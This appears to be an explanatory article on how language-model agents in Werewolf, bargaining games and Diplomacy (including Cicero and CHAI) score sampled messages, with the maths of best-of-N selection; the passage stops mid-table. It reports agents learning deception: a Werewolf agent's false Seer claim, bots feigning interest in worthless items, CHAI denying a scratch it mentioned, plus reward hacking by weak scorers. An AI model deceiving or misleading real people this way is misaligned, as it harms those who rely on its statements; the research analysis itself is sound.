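# How language-model agents choose what to say in strategic games by scoring sampled messages

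## What it means to choose among sampled messages

Language-model agents play games in which much of the play is talk. They bargain over goods, arrange alliances in the board game Diplomacy, and argue about who is lying in the party game Werewolf. The simplest agents prompt a language model for a message and send whatever it returns. Others have the language model write several messages at the same point in the game, score them with a separately trained model, and send one that scores well.

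Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*. The agent is player 4 and secretly a Werewolf. It has noted that player 1 is probably the Seer, the one player who can check the roles of others, and it has three drafts of what to say in the daytime discussion. In the first, player 4 claims to be the Seer and reports that last night's check exposed player 1 as a Werewolf. In the second, it casts vague suspicion on players 2 and 3 and asks everyone to look at their behaviour. In the third, it says it would rather listen for now. The first draft is a lie that could remove the Werewolves' most dangerous opponent, or turn the vote against player 4 if the others believe player 1 instead. Each player speaks only once a day, so the agent has to choose one draft.

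The language model that writes the drafts is the generator. The drafts are candidate messages, and together they form the candidate set. The scorer is a learned model that gives each candidate a number, such as the expected game result if the agent sends it, and the selection rule turns those numbers into a choice. The whole agent is then a policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation) with two steps. Write h for the game so far as the player has seen it. The generator draws a candidate set C with probability G(C | h). The selection rule picks a message m from C with probability S(m | h, C), which depends on the scores and is zero for any message outside C. The probability that the agent says m is

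π(m | h) = Σ_C G(C | h) · S(m | h, C).

The best-known selection rule, called best-of-N, picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also studies a softer rule, which draws a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. For example, candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at λ = 1, and 95%, 5% and less than 1% at λ = 3. A third option is to discard the lowest-scoring candidates and choose among the rest by other means. Randomness is useful in games because opponents soon recognise a Werewolf who makes the same accusation every time. The agent built by Xu and colleagues draws at random from its three drafts.

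### The two games, and cheap talk

Seven-player Werewolf has two Werewolves, one Seer, one Doctor and three Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, while everyone else knows only their own role. Each night the Werewolves pick a victim. The Doctor, who doesn't know their choice, protects one player, and the Seer checks one player to find out whether they are a Werewolf. In the morning all players hear who died, if anyone. The survivors speak once each in a fixed order, then vote simultaneously or abstain. The player with the most votes leaves without revealing their role, with ties broken at random. The Seer, Doctor and Villagers win together once both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win once there are as many of them as other players. If the Doctor saves nobody, one wrong vote on the first day is enough for the Werewolves to win on the second night, so a player may get only one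 speech in which to prevent that loss.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which sustains one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright, but the surviving players can also agree on a draw. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate, mostly in private pairs, then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. All units have equal strength and there are no dice, so a unit can dislodge another only with support from neighbouring units, which may belong to another player. Almost every conquest therefore needs another player's help, but the rules don't oblige players to carry out the orders they promised.

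Economists use the term cheap talk for messages like these, which bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoff. They can affect the result only through what listeners believe, but that effect can be large. Suppose a Villager hears one of the six other players claim to be the Seer, and that one of the six is the Seer and two are Werewolves. If the Seer always makes the claim, each Werewolf makes it with probability q, and nobody else does, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the speaker is the Seer is 1/(1 + 2q). That chance is 100% if Werewolves never make the claim, 50% if they make it half the time and 33% if they always do. At q = 1/4, the chance that the speaker is a Werewolf is one in three, the same as before the claim. The value of a message thus depends on how often listeners expect players in each role to send it, so a scorer that learned the effect of Seer claims on one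 group of listeners may misjudge their effect on the next. Choosing messages for their effect on what listeners believe and do is strategic communication whether the messages are true or false, so the real Seer's claim is as strategic as a Werewolf's.

### How a scorer learns

Scorers of this kind come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. An outcome reward depends only on how the game ends, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It accurately records the result but comes only once per game, so a Werewolf who wins on the second night learns nothing directly about which sentence on the first day helped.

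A value function, which is a learned estimate of the result a player can expect from a given situation, eases this problem. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a value of 0.6 means a 60% chance of winning. If the estimate is good, an agent can judge candidate messages by comparing the value of the game after each one, without waiting for the game to end.

Training takes many games, which self-play supplies by having the agent play copies of itself. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game programs, combined learned policy and value functions with search and self-play. Self-play is less straightforward with language than in Go, because copies of one agent can settle into conventions that no human partner shares, and a bluff that fools a copy may not fool anyone else.

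### Coverage

An agent can select only from the messages its generator wrote. If each independent draft has probability p of being a good message, a set of N drafts contains at least one good message with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, this probability is 27% with three drafts and 57% with eight, and reaching 90% requires 22 drafts. For p = 0.01, it is only 8% with eight drafts, and reaching 90% requires 230. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that sampling in general has diminishing returns. At p = 0.1, the fourth draft raises the probability by 7 percentage points and the ninth by 4.

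To succeed, an agent needs at least one good draft in the set and a scorer that picks a good one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) write the chance of success as a sum over k, the number of good drafts in the set. Each term is the probability of drawing k good drafts times the probability that the scorer's top pick is one of them. Suppose there are N drafts, each with probability p of being good. If the scores are pure noise, the second factor is k/N and the sum equals p, however many drafts there are. If the scorer is perfect, the sum is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and eight drafts, a scorer that is no worse than chance therefore succeeds between 10% and 57% of the time.

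Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that poor coverage and scorer error make each other worse. When messages are simply good or bad, their coverage coefficient is 1/p, where p is the chance that a sampled message is good. If p is 1/16 or less, then for any method that only samples from a generator and reads scores, there are problems on which the result falls short of the target by at least ¼ · √(ε²/p), where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this shortfall is 0.1 at p = 1/16 and 0.25 at p = 1/100. Extra sampling does not remove this worst-case shortfall.

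The coverage formula assumes independent draws, but real agents are often designed so that each draw depends on the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues have the generator write its statements one at a time, with the earlier ones in the prompt and an instruction to make the next one strategically different. If the generator would otherwise write the same accusation nine times in ten, this should produce a wider range of statements than three independent draws would. The numbers above are therefore a baseline for comparison and don't predict the coverage of such agents.

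### Overestimation

If eight drafts are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score will still exceed the true value by about 1.42 standard deviations on average, because the agent picks the draft with the largest error. If the scorer estimates winning chances with a standard error of 5 points and every draft truly gives 50%, the winner's score will average about 57%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the factors for four and sixteen candidates as 1.03 and 1.77. The factor grows slowly after that. It never exceeds √(2 log N), which is only 3.7 for a thousand candidates; *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates this classical bound.

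Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, since the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. Decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse. In the example, the agent loses nothing by its choice because all eight drafts were equally good. The inflated number does harm when it is used for something else, such as a comparison with the value of staying silent.

When the drafts do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and scorer error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of eight scores about 10 points above the average draft, and half of that lead is real. The real share is the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of the scores, so a lead measured by a noisy scorer should be heavily discounted. Hu and Tang checked this arithmetic on a different task with the same statistics, in which language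 models rewrote their own instructions and kept the best of four rewrites. With 16 test questions per rewrite, the winner's true lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

### How far selection can move an agent

Best-of-N changes what the agent says, and the change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the messages the new agent sends, of the logarithm of the ratio between each message's new probability and its old one. The standard bound for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the divergence is at most 0.43 for three candidates, 1.20 for eight and 5.9 for a thousand.

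This expression is an upper bound on the true divergence, although many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, for independent draws from a finite set of possible responses with no tied scores. The bound is close to the true value when the generator is unlikely to write the same response twice. In their counterexample, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as more responses are sampled. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same bound by a more general route, along with bounds for other measures of divergence.

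Beirami and colleagues show that the scorer can rank the best of N sampled messages above a single fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of the N + 1 messages is equally likely to rank highest and the selecting agent drew N of them. That limit is 75% for three candidates and 89% for eight.

An agent can send a message m only if m is among its N drafts. If the drafts are sampled independently, the chance of that is at most N times the chance of writing m in a single draft. For example, if the generator writes a particular lie once in a thousand drafts, an agent that samples eight drafts per message will send that lie in at most 8 of every thousand messages on average, no matter how the scorer was trained.

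### When more candidates make things worse

A larger N improves coverage but also makes it more likely that a scoring error determines which message is chosen. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for best-of-N with one term that shrinks roughly as 1/N and another that grows as √N times the scorer's typical error. They saw both effects on grade-school maths problems when they took the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini. A stronger scorer with 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 13.1%, but a weak one with 1.4 billion lowered it by 5.6%, an effect called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

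Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, partly defend best-of-N. They judge it by how often its response beats a reference response in a pairwise comparison, and prove that it is optimal by that standard when N is well tuned. A large, badly chosen N can still do harm.

How many candidates is too many depends on the scorer's errors on bad ones. Yano and colleagues work out the case in which good and bad responses both have normally distributed scores, and good ones score higher on average while bad ones vary more. The best-scoring bad response catches up with the best-scoring good one at around N = exp(d²/2s²) candidates, where d is the gap between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With s = 0.5, that is about 7 candidates when d = 1 and about 3,000 when d = 2. The formula is only a rough guide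 at small N, but the threshold is very sensitive to these values. A scorer that rates reckless bluffs erratically, perhaps because few occurred in its training data, could lead the agent to choose them even when N is small.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, distinguish the effects of different types of scoring error as the number of candidates, N, grows. Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality never make a larger N harmful. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, eventually make the result no better than a random pick, and errors that are largest on bad responses can make it worse than random. In real sets of responses, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly 64 to 256 candidates.

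For an agent with three or eight drafts, coverage looks like the tighter constraint. The main reason for doubt is that this evidence comes from maths, code and general questions, where the right answer is fixed. In a game, the quality of a message depends on opponents who may adapt to it.

### Why select instead of retraining

The most common reason for accepting these limits, rather than training the language model itself to say the right thing, is the data and computation that training requires. Xu and colleagues judged that fine-tuning their language model would take too much of both, so they trained a small network to choose among its drafts instead. Another reason is that the developers of many strong models keep the weights private and sell only the outputs, which are enough for selection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that best-of-N needs no extra training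 and works with almost any model.

The third reason is that selection helps keep messages in ordinary English. An outcome reward doesn't favour ordinary English, so a model trained on it alone could drift towards odd phrases that happen to sway its training partners. A selecting agent sends only what its generator wrote, and choosing among N samples can make a message at most N times as likely as it was under the generator, so rare oddities stay fairly rare. The same limit also keeps unusual but excellent messages rare.

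Selection also requires the agent to generate N drafts for every message it sends, for as long as it is in use. Retraining is done once, and it can raise p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the coverage of eight drafts from 8% to 57%. At p = 0.01, an agent that only samples and selects needs 84 drafts to reach 57%.

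## Negotiation bots that scored candidate sentences

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) described a bargaining agent that wrote ten messages at each turn and sent the one with the best predicted result. It came five years before Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy agent. The agent played a game in which two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and the values are set so that the two players can't both score 10. They chat freely until one of them signals a deal, then each separately enters the split. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

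Lewis and colleagues paid online workers to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues, in which people reached agreement 80% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time, to predict these dialogues from one player's side, given that player's item values. The network also learned to predict the partner's words, so it could simulate a whole conversation by itself. Another part of the network predicted the final split of the items.

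An agent that simply samples its messages from this network writes fluently but gives in too easily, partly because there are far fewer ways to say yes than to make a counter-offer, so each way of saying yes is more probable.

### Scoring a sentence by simulating the rest of the talk

Lewis and colleagues call their remedy dialogue rollouts. At each turn, the agent takes four steps:

1. Sample ten complete messages from the network.
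2. For each message, simulate the rest of the dialogue five times, with the network writing both players' lines.
3. At the end of each simulation, find the most probable split and count the agent's points. Multiply them by the probability of that split, because the players score nothing if their entries differ.
4. Average the five results for each message and send the message with the highest average.

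In a smaller example with invented numbers, the items are one book, two hats and three balls. The book is worth 4 points to the agent, each hat 3 and the balls nothing. The partner has offered the agent both hats, worth 6 points, and wants to keep the rest. The agent samples three replies and simulates each four times, and it is always clear how the items are split.

| Candidate message | Final points in four simulations | Average |
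|---|---|---|
| "Deal." | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 |
| "I need the book and both hats." | 10, 6, 6, 0 | 5.5 |
| "I want the balls and both hats." | 10, 10, 6, 6 | 8.0 |

The agent sends the third message, although it has no use for the balls. In two of the simulations, the partner gives up the book to keep them. If real people found the demand annoying and walked out half the time, the true results would be more like 10, 6, 0 and 0. The average would be 4, so the agent should have said "Deal."

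With five simulations per message, chance can also inflate the top score, an effect known as the winner's curse. If a message's final scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good messages will score about 2 points too high on average. More simulations would reduce this error but would not correct for a simulated partner that gives in more readily than people do.

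### Results against the simulated partner and against people

Lewis and colleagues compared the imitation agent with three others: one that adds rollouts, one whose network they trained further by reinforcement learning, and one that does both. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores zero, and the partner's score is in brackets.

| Agent | Score against imitation agent | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
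|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 (5.5) | 87.9% | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 (4.2) | 89.9% | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 (5.1) | 92.9% | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 (4.2) | 94.4% | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

Rollouts added 1.9 points against the imitation agent but only 0.5 against people. The first figure is close to a best case, because the opponent is the same network that the rollouts use to predict replies. The agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points in the deals it made with people, against 6.2 for the imitation agent, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its overall score was no better. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and while the simulated partner usually gave in, people often refused to make a deal and scored nothing.

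The agent with both methods also learned to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it did this because such phrases usually came at the end of the recorded dialogues, so the network predicted that the partner would accept whatever followed.

Lewis and colleagues also found many cases where an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later "conceded" it. In their example, the agent values only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first offers the ball in return for everything else, including four books it has no use for. The human refuses, saying the ball is worth nothing to them, though it is worth 2 points. The agent then asks for just the hats, the human accepts, and the agent gets all 10 of its possible points. The researchers call this deception that the agents learned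 without anyone designing it. An opening demand for nearly everything is also ordinary haggling, so the example is weaker evidence of deceit than a false statement would be. It does show that the score doesn't distinguish between an honest request and a feigned one.

When Lewis and colleagues let two agents learn from each other through reinforcement learning, the agents' messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and added a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement-learning updates. Even so, the network became slightly worse at predicting human messages. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words, rose from 5.5 to 5.9.

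### Choosing the act before the words

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, dealt with the drift by keeping the wording out of reinforcement learning. They used a richer task in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a real Craigslist advertisement, and collected 6,682 human dialogues. In their agent, a parser uses simple rules to reduce each incoming message to a coarse act, such as propose(price=150). A manager chooses the act to answer with, and a generator looks up a sentence that people used for that act in a similar context and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the manager, which chooses among fewer than ten types of act.

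Online workers chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonable and human their behaviour was. An agent that learned to maximise its own gain word by word scored 1.7, and three sentences made up 82% of its output. The version that learned to choose dialogue acts scored 2.8. Both got their full target price when they made a deal, but the first made a deal in only 31% of conversations and the second in 22%, compared with 91% for pairs of people.

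Choosing acts first had improved the language, but the bots were still stubborn. He and colleagues again blame the simulated partner, which often agreed after a few rounds of insistence, while people did not. Their most successful remedy combined a learned model that chose the type of act with a hand-written rule that set each counter-offer halfway between the two sides' current prices. That agent closed 75% of its deals, got better prices than the average person and had the highest rating of any bot, 3.6.

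### CHAI: a scorer trained on recorded dialogues

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a scorer directly on the Craigslist dialogues, without a simulated partner. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, uses only records of past behaviour. CHAI plays the seller. At each turn, a version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) fine-tuned on the dialogues writes five replies with a gap for the price. The agent samples five prices, which makes 25 candidates, and a small network scores each one.

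The score is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent sends that reply at that point in the conversation. A sale earns a reward of 10 times the sale price divided by the list price, and a rejected offer earns a reward of −20. CHAI picks a reply at random, with probability proportional to exp(score), because always sending the top candidate made the conversations monotonous. A reply expected to bring in an extra 10% of the list price is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be sent.

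To train the scorer, the standard method takes each recorded reply a in situation s and moves its score towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation after the buyer's answer, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum runs over every reply a′ the seller could make next. Most of those replies appear nowhere in the records. The network has no data to correct their scores, so some are far too high, and the maximum picks those out. This is the winner's curse with a worse consequence, because the inflated score becomes the training target for the reply before it and the error spreads back through the dialogue. An agent learning from live conversations would eventually try the overrated reply and see it fail.

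Verma and colleagues tried three corrections:

- **Proposal sampling** takes the maximum over only five replies written by GPT-2, which resemble those in the records.
- **Conservative Q-learning** also adds a penalty, log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded reply), which pushes down high scores in general and pushes up the score of the reply a person actually sent.
- **Behaviour regularisation** learns which prices to propose while keeping them close to recorded ones, and replaces the maximum with an average.

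They tested each version in 200 negotiations with each of five simulated buyers. GPT-2 alone sold the item 33% of the time and earned 21% of the list price on average, counting failed sales as zero. The three versions with a scorer sold it 82%, 89% and 80% of the time and earned 65% to 67%. The choice of correction mattered much less than having a scorer. The best of He and colleagues' agents earned about the same, 66%, but needed hand-designed acts. The reinforcement-learning agent of Lewis and colleagues sold the item 78% of the time but earned only 28%.

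All these buyers were bots based on the system of He and colleagues, so the figures don't measure how much CHAI would earn selling to people. Sixteen volunteers also talked to CHAI and rated it more coherent than GPT-2 alone (3.9 against 2.7 out of 5) and more human-like (3.5 against 2.5). They rated the two about equally fluent, as expected, since the same model writes the sentences for both.

The results also depended heavily on the penalty for a rejected offer. In a smaller test against one simulated buyer, a version rewarded only for price sold 34% of the time and earned 29% of the list price. The standard penalty raised these figures to 66% and 51%, and a larger one to 90% and 68%. The reward did not favour true statements, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. CHAI told one buyer that a device had a small scratch and later denied it, though GPT-2 could also contradict itself by accident.

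### Explicit scores in 2026

Language models can now write a whole negotiation unaided, but they don't always bargain well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents inferred a partner's preferences accurately and early but did not reliably use them to make better offers. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. These findings are an argument for computing the offer separately.

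*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) describes an agent for a game in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three goods, which gives six possible rankings. A language model rates how well the dialogue fits each ranking the partner might have, and Bayes' rule turns the ratings into probabilities. The agent then scores every possible split by adding its own points to the partner's expected points. Since points add up across packages, the best split gives each package to whoever is expected to value it more, so the agent gives up packages the partner values more even when it would gain points by keeping them.

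On 150 recorded dialogues, the mean squared error of these probabilities was 0.085. Assigning equal probability to all six rankings gives 0.139, and a prompted model with 70 billion parameters did worse, at 0.194. Yet the prompted model predicted people's decisions to accept or reject more accurately than the agent did. Replacing the agent's inferred beliefs with equal probabilities even improved its predictions slightly. Predicting people's choices is different from scoring well, and Cui and Lin did not test live play, so it remains open whether the better beliefs win more points.

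They also trained a smaller language model to write out both the beliefs and the action. Replacing its stated belief with a false one changed its action on only 1.8% of turns, so an agent of this kind can report a sensible belief and act almost independently of it. The original agent, by contrast, computes its scores from the belief.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, go further and let a fixed formula set every price. A language model, if there is one, only puts the price into words. They cite He and colleagues as the model for this separation. Their agent buys transport for a freight broker. After a fraction t of the available rounds, it has moved t^(1/β) of the way from its lowest price to its target, where β is 3 divided by the gap between the two prices in percent. Halfway through, it has conceded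 79% of a 1% gap but only 10% of a 10% gap. In simulated negotiations, the formula reached about as many agreements and saved about as much as a language model with 20 billion parameters that set its own prices, using a small fraction of the computation. For its simulated opponents, *TERMS-Bench* (2026) also fixes the action and price first, then instructs a language model to voice them unchanged.

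The widest comparison comes from de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, who ran nine negotiator designs in a simulated freight market and then tested nine language models against three of them. One of the two strongest designs in that test fits a line to the other side's past offers to estimate what it will accept. It then chooses the price x that maximises

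P(x) · v(x) + (1 − P(x)) · V(x),

where P(x) is the chance of acceptance, v(x) the value of the deal and V(x) the value of bargaining on after a refusal. Dialogue rollouts estimated much the same thing by simulation. The other design learned to imitate the first one's offers. Against these two, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none, with four inconclusive.

That result is weak evidence about today's best models. The nine tested were older open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and one of them timed out on nearly every call. The strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any buyer of transport, but its lead was not statistically significant. The agents exchanged only prices, so the tournament did not test wording. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues work for a freight technology company, as do two of the three people who developed the pricing formula.

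Their tournament also showed, as work in 2017 had, that training partners matter. A reinforcement-learning agent that had practised only in isolated negotiations won business in 62% of rounds in a balanced market, but in 16% when customers were scarce and rivals could undercut it.

The main alternative to a separate scorer is to train the language model itself with reinforcement learning. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way earned more than twice the reward of much larger frontier models. The old trade-off between better deals and fewer deals still sometimes appears. The smallest model in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), with 2.3 billion parameters, gained 6% more per deal after training but closed 91% of deals instead of 94%, so its overall score barely changed.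 In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. Imitation training had made their models hold out for better terms and lose deals, and reinforcement learning then recovered the deals but worsened the terms. They attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance.

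## Cicero: scoring Diplomacy messages by their predicted effect

The negotiation bots talked to one partner about one deal, but a Diplomacy player holds up to six private conversations at once. Cicero negotiates in ordinary English, whereas several earlier Diplomacy programs used a structured syntax (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's design. A planner chooses moves, a language model puts them into words, and a series of filters discards bad drafts. One filter scores each draft by how it would change the listener's next move.

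### From a plan to a draft

In an example from the paper, England has suggested to France that both send a fleet into the English Channel. Equally strong units that try to enter the same space block each other, so neither country would get the Channel. France declines because its fleet has to leave Brest for the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. If Cicero is playing England, its planner settles on a pair of moves in which England's fleet goes from London to the North Sea and France's fleet goes to the Mid-Atlantic, as France said it would. The language model takes these moves, the board and the conversation as input, and writes "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

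Bakhtin and colleagues call such a set of planned moves for the speaker and listener an "intent." It covers all of both countries' units for the current turn, plus a short forecast of later turns.

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on internet text, then on 12.9 million human messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. Those records contain messages and orders but no intents, so the researchers had to infer the orders proposed in each message. They trained a second model to predict orders from the conversation up to that message, because the sender's actual orders could reflect a lie or a later change of plan. They first removed the 5% of turns in which a lie seemed most likely, judging by how probable a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the next turn. They also added two invented messages in which both players confirm their orders, so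 that the model would treat the proposal as agreed. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred orders matched the text 97% of the time, against 77% for the simplest version.

The language model trained on human messages, each paired with its inferred intent, and during play the planner supplies the intent. Two expert players, both co-authors, rated drafts in 126 situations without knowing which version had generated them.

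| What the language model reads | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Intents thus improve the drafts before they are scored. They also contain much of Cicero's strategy, because the planner chooses which move to propose to the listener. It considers only moves at least a tenth as likely as the listener's most likely move, according to both its own prediction and a model of what people would talk about at that point. Of these, it picks the move with the highest expected value for Cicero.

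Cicero uses the move it actually plans to make as its own part of the intent. This makes Cicero easier to coordinate with, but its messages can also reveal to an enemy where it plans to attack. The value-based filter exists mainly to catch such messages.

### Predicting what people will do

To plan, Cicero needs to predict the moves of six people. A model trained to imitate people's moves, given the board and the conversation, is easy to fool. In one position, such a model gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. People usually write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

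Cicero corrects the imitation model with a planning algorithm called piKL. The algorithm assumes that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

The first term is the player's expected score when the others follow their own policies, π₋ᵢ. The second is a penalty for leaving human-like play. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's policy and τᵢ, the imitation model's prediction, which the researchers call the anchor policy. The number λ sets the price of departing from the anchor. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each move a a probability proportional to

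τᵢ(a) · exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ),

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score of that move. An advantage of λ in expected score therefore multiplies a move's odds by e, about 2.7. Since every player's best policy depends on everyone else's, piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

In an invented example, England has only the two options above. The anchor gives Belgium a probability of 85% and Norway 15%, but Norway is worth 0.06 more in expected score. At λ = 0.02, piKL predicts Norway with 78% probability, and the false thanks have lost most of their effect. Norway's probability is only 18% at λ = 0.3, while at λ = 0.001 Norway is practically certain.

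People differ in how closely they follow the conversation, so Cicero uses six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3, and rescales them to suit the position. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* introduced this variant, called DiL-piKL. The paper also describes Diplodocus, an agent that played Diplomacy without messages in a 200-game tournament with 62 people.

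A message changes the anchor, and piKL then discounts the message if acting on it would be against the sender's interest. Cicero has no lie detector during play. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce, and its move depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England would withdraw its fleet, and withdrew its own. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero expected an attack and attacked first. When England agreed but also asked France to abandon two exposed positions, Cicero withdrew its fleet but left its armies in place.

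Because the conversations are private, Cicero runs this calculation separately for each pair made up of itself and one other player, then combines the six predictions. For its own orders, it chooses the move a that maximises u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a). The second term has a small weight, so consistency with the conversation matters mainly when moves have similar values. If the conversation makes one move a tenth as likely as another, Cicero will still prefer the less likely move when it is worth about 0.007 more.

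### What reinforcement learning trained

All these expected scores come from a value function that takes the board and recent orders as input, but none of the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it by self-play, together with a policy that predicts the moves of all seven players. They trained the language model only to imitate human messages, never with a reward, so its English could not drift as the language of self-trained negotiation bots did.

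One practical reason for this split was that simulating six conversations per player on every turn of every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The same group had also found that, even without language, a Diplomacy agent trained purely by self-play did badly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned how human allies expect each other to behave.

Cicero's self-play therefore used a version of piKL, which penalised moves that people would be unlikely to make. Its anchor policy predicted all the players' moves jointly. In the human game records, France and Germany often make coordinated moves because they arranged them privately, and a joint prediction preserves this pattern. Self-play could thus account for the effects of negotiation even though the copies of the agent never exchanged messages.

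Cicero's test games ended after 1908, and each player's score was a share of the total, proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. A player with 10 centres facing six players with 4 each would score 100/196, or 51%. An outright victory scored 100%, and the average over the seven players was always 14.3%.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the value estimates. In simulated games against six copies of an agent that only imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0%, compared with 25.8% when its value function was learned from human games alone.

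### Scoring a draft by the listener's next move

The value-based filter brings these parts together. Let h be the game and conversation so far, m a draft, and a\* the move Cicero intends to play. Cicero scores the draft in three steps:

1. Add m to the conversation and ask the imitation model for new anchor policies, as if Cicero had sent it.
2. Run piKL again to predict the listener's moves. Call the result π(b | h, m), the probability that the listener plays b.
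3. Keep a\* fixed and average its value over those moves:

score(m) = Σ_b π(b | h, m) · u(a\*, b).

Here u(a\*, b) is Cicero's expected final score if it plays a\* and the listener plays b, averaged over what the other five players may do. The listener can react to the draft but not to a\* itself, since real opponents don't see Cicero's orders in advance.

Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agent scored a sentence by simulating the rest of the conversation. Cicero scores a message by predicting the players' moves without simulating further conversation. Moves are easier to predict and value than dialogue.

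Suppose Cicero plays France and plans to move from Burgundy into Munich, a German supply centre. If the German army in Munich stays, the attack fails and France can expect a final score of 0.150. If it moves east against Russia, France takes Munich and can expect 0.210. A draft message that would make Germany stay with probability d therefore scores 0.210 − 0.060 · d. The numbers and messages in this example are invented.

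| Draft to Germany | Chance that Germany stays | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking Munich this turn, sorry." | 95% | 0.153 | dropped |
| "Could you leave Munich open for me?" | 90% | 0.156 | dropped |
| "Your army in Munich makes me nervous." | 80% | 0.162 | dropped |
| "What are you planning this year?" | 50% | 0.180 | kept |
| "How are things with England?" | 45% | 0.183 | kept |
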